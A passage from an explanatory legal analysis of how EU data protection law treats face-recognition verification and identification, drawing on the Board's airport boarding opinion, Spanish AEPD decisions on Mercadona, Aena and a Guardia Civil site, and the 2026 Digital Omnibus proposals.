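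The Board was mainly concerned about what could happen to the stored data. A thief who obtained a central database of faces and names might be able to identify those passengers elsewhere, and they could not change their faces as they would change a password. If each passenger keeps the template or the key, a single breach should expose fewer people. Passengers can also end the arrangement by deleting the data from their phone.

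The Board weighed this risk against only a "slight increase in convenience and speed". An airport could achieve much the same result with templates stored on phones, or with staff checking documents. The third arrangement therefore failed the tests of necessity and proportionality, even though the airport would typically delete the data after 48 hours. The Board noted that the airport could later change that period.

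The Board accepted the two arrangements that combine one-to-one matching with control by the passenger, and rejected the two that combine one-to-many matching with control by a company. The four cases therefore do not show how much of the problem was storage and how much was searching. The Board did not assess one-to-one matching against templates that the company can read, a method a bank might use to recognise callers by voice. Its concerns about theft and loss of control would apply there too, but its concern about searching a whole database would not.

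Even the accepted arrangements are lawful only if the airport can show that no less intrusive method would work as well. EU law has no uniform rule requiring airports and airlines to compare the name on a boarding pass with an identity document. Where national law does not require an identity check, the Board considers a biometric check excessive. Identical pods could therefore be lawful at an airport in one country and unlawful at an airport in another, even though they would have the same class under the AI Act.

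### Consent and a way to refuse

The Board described what valid consent from passengers would require, but did not decide whether their consent would be valid. People must be able to refuse without much longer delays or extra costs, and airports may not reward those who agree. The cameras must also not scan anyone who has not agreed, which an airport could ensure with separate, clearly marked lanes.

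That last condition is a problem for the smart corridor in the Commission's draft because its cameras capture everyone who walks through. A venue that relies on consent would need to keep unregistered visitors out of the corridor. A stadium that checks every fan against a blacklist could hardly rely on consent, because a fan who refuses the scan does not get in. It would need another exception under Article 9, most likely one based on a specific law.

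The Board also lists minimum safeguards for the arrangements it accepts, including regular checks for age, gender and racial bias, staff who can deal with false rejections, and a workable alternative for people the system rejects. An airport may find other safeguards that achieve the same goals. The AI Act's verification exclusion has no such conditions, so data protection law can partly fill the gap this leaves for people who fail a compulsory check.

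### Spain's decisions on one-to-many systems

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has dealt with both kinds of matching. In 2021, it penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for a trial of one-to-many face recognition in some of its shops, intended to keep out people whom courts had banned. The system would now be on the high-risk list because it scanned shoppers without their active involvement.

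The AEPD's largest biometrics case concerned a system that passengers had volunteered to use. The airport operator Aena began trials of biometric boarding in 2019, and more than 62,000 people used the system, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program*. It controlled access at security, boarding and self-service bag drop, according to the AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, a later ruling that refused a request for the case file.

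The programme used both kinds of matching. According to Aena's *Airport biometric privacy policy*, enrolment began with a one-to-one comparison between a selfie and the photo on the passenger's identity document. Aena then discarded the templates from that comparison and saved the selfie and identity details in its biometric database. The AEPD describes the later checks at the airport as identification.

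The AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 for infringing Article 35 of the GDPR, as Spain's official gazette recorded in March 2026 (BOE, 2026). Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it. According to the law firm CMS, Aena's assessment did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. CMS calls the fine the largest for data protection in Spain to date. The AEPD also suspended the face recognition until Aena completes an adequate assessment, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025).

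Aena (2025) said it would challenge the decision in court. It called the duty to prepare the assessment a formal obligation and the fine disproportionate. It also says that passengers took part voluntarily and gave informed consent. The word "formal" understates the duty, because the assessment is where an organisation has to explain why it needs people's facial data at all. But because the fine rests on Article 35, it supports the view that central storage is itself unlawful less strongly than the Board's opinion does.

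Aena's system would probably not have been high-risk under point 1(a), because passengers volunteered and presented themselves at the checkpoints. Aena defended the system on similar grounds, arguing that people had chosen to take part. But under the GDPR, Aena would have had to show that the processing was necessary even if passengers had given valid consent.

### Spain's decisions on one-to-one systems

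The AEPD was more favourable to a one-to-one system at a site of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. Visitors, workers and people living on the site would each carry their own template, with no central database. In its reply, *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, the AEPD confirmed that authentication involves specially protected data. But it reasoned that such a local check carries less risk than a search, so the law authorising it can be less detailed than a law authorising mass identification without people's knowledge.

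The Guardia Civil had cited Spain's law on critical infrastructure, but the AEPD found that this law does not cover police premises. The AEPD relied instead on Spain's police data protection law and the security forces' general duty to guard public buildings, but added that a more specific law would be desirable. Much depends on the legal basis, even when a system stores little data centrally and has a strong security reason.

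The law firm ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) dates the reply to 18 July 2025 and calls it a turning point. The AEPD had previously tended to reject biometric entry systems because less intrusive methods existed. ECIJA also emphasises the authority's openness to consent as a legal basis, though its *Nota informativa control de acceso biométrico* (2025) does not call this a general change of policy. A police site that holds secret material has an unusually strong case for biometrics, so the AEPD may not treat a gym or an office the same way.

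The AEPD also mentions the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which bans platforms from using biometric data to identify workers by searching a database but permits one-to-one checks that are otherwise lawful. A delivery company in the EU could therefore ask couriers for selfies, as Uber Eats did in Britain, if it met the GDPR's conditions.

A more recent AEPD decision shows how demanding those conditions can be. It concerns a digital identity app that stores a template of the user's face and compares it with a new picture whenever the user proves their identity. *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026), a critical commentary by the trade association AVPA, reports that the AEPD found users do not consent freely if they have to accept face matching to use the app. The case is now before the Spanish courts.

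AVPA, which represents age verification companies, objects that the obvious alternatives are less secure. People can share a PIN or have it stolen, and some passkeys (login keys stored on a device) can also be shared, so a child could borrow an adult's proof of age. This is a serious objection for services that must know who is holding the phone. But AVPA goes too far when it claims that a younger sibling cannot unlock a face-protected identity, because siblings are among the people face recognition confuses most easily. AVPA also acknowledges that the technical framework for the EU's digital identity wallet accepts a PIN as an alternative.

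### Purpose and participation against necessity and control

A product's class under the AI Act depends mainly on its purpose and on whether people take an active part. Under data protection law, each controller has to justify its own use of the product. It must show why it needs biometrics, which legal basis it has, whether any consent is free, and how it stores the data. The results can differ in either direction:

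| System | High-risk under point 1(a)? | Position under data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one boarding with phone-held templates | No | Acceptable in principle |
| One-to-many boarding for volunteers, with a central database | Probably not | Not compatible, according to the Board |
| Shop cameras looking for banned people | Yes | The AEPD penalised Mercadona's trial |
| Police search of recordings for a robbery suspect | Yes | Lawful if strictly necessary and authorised by law |

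Participation matters under both laws, but it means active involvement under the AI Act and free consent under the GDPR. An employee who must use a face scanner to enter the workplace is actively involved, like the suspect photographed in custody, but the GDPR's requirement of free consent is hard to meet when the employee could be fired for refusing. Active involvement can therefore take a system off the high-risk list without giving the operator a legal basis for using it.

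Data protection law does not fully replace the AI Act's product rules. An airport has to check that its boarding software is accurate enough, but if the software is not high-risk, Article 15 of the AI Act does not require the vendor to state its accuracy. The airport may have to negotiate for that information or run its own tests.

### What the 2026 changes would alter

ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) explains that the EU has been revising its digital laws in two separate processes. The AI Act amendments are already law. They permit the use of sensitive data to test for bias, but that permission does not cover verifying people's identities by face.

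The second track would amend the GDPR itself. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, the Commission has proposed a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification where the person has sole control of the data and the means of verification. A company could then offer such a check without relying on explicit consent.

Templates that never leave a user's phone would fit this exception best. An encrypted central database might also qualify, if a user who holds the only key counts as having sole control. Neither a bank that keeps readable voice templates nor a one-to-many boarding system like Aena's would qualify. The exception would lift only the Article 9 prohibition, so an operator would still have to show that the check was necessary and, where the risk is high, assess its impact first.

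The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the exception in a joint opinion that *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* dates to 10 February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they also want the preamble to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive verification methods where reasonable. This would keep organisations from using the exception to justify requiring a face scan when a PIN would be enough.

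The Commission's package would also have changed the definition of personal data, a change the two bodies opposed. A narrower definition could have helped an airport argue that encrypted templates it cannot decrypt are not personal data in its hands. The member states want to keep the existing definition, according to White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026).

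The Council adopted that negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still has to agree a final text with Parliament. For now, a company that wants to verify customers by face must rely on one of the existing exceptions in Article 9.
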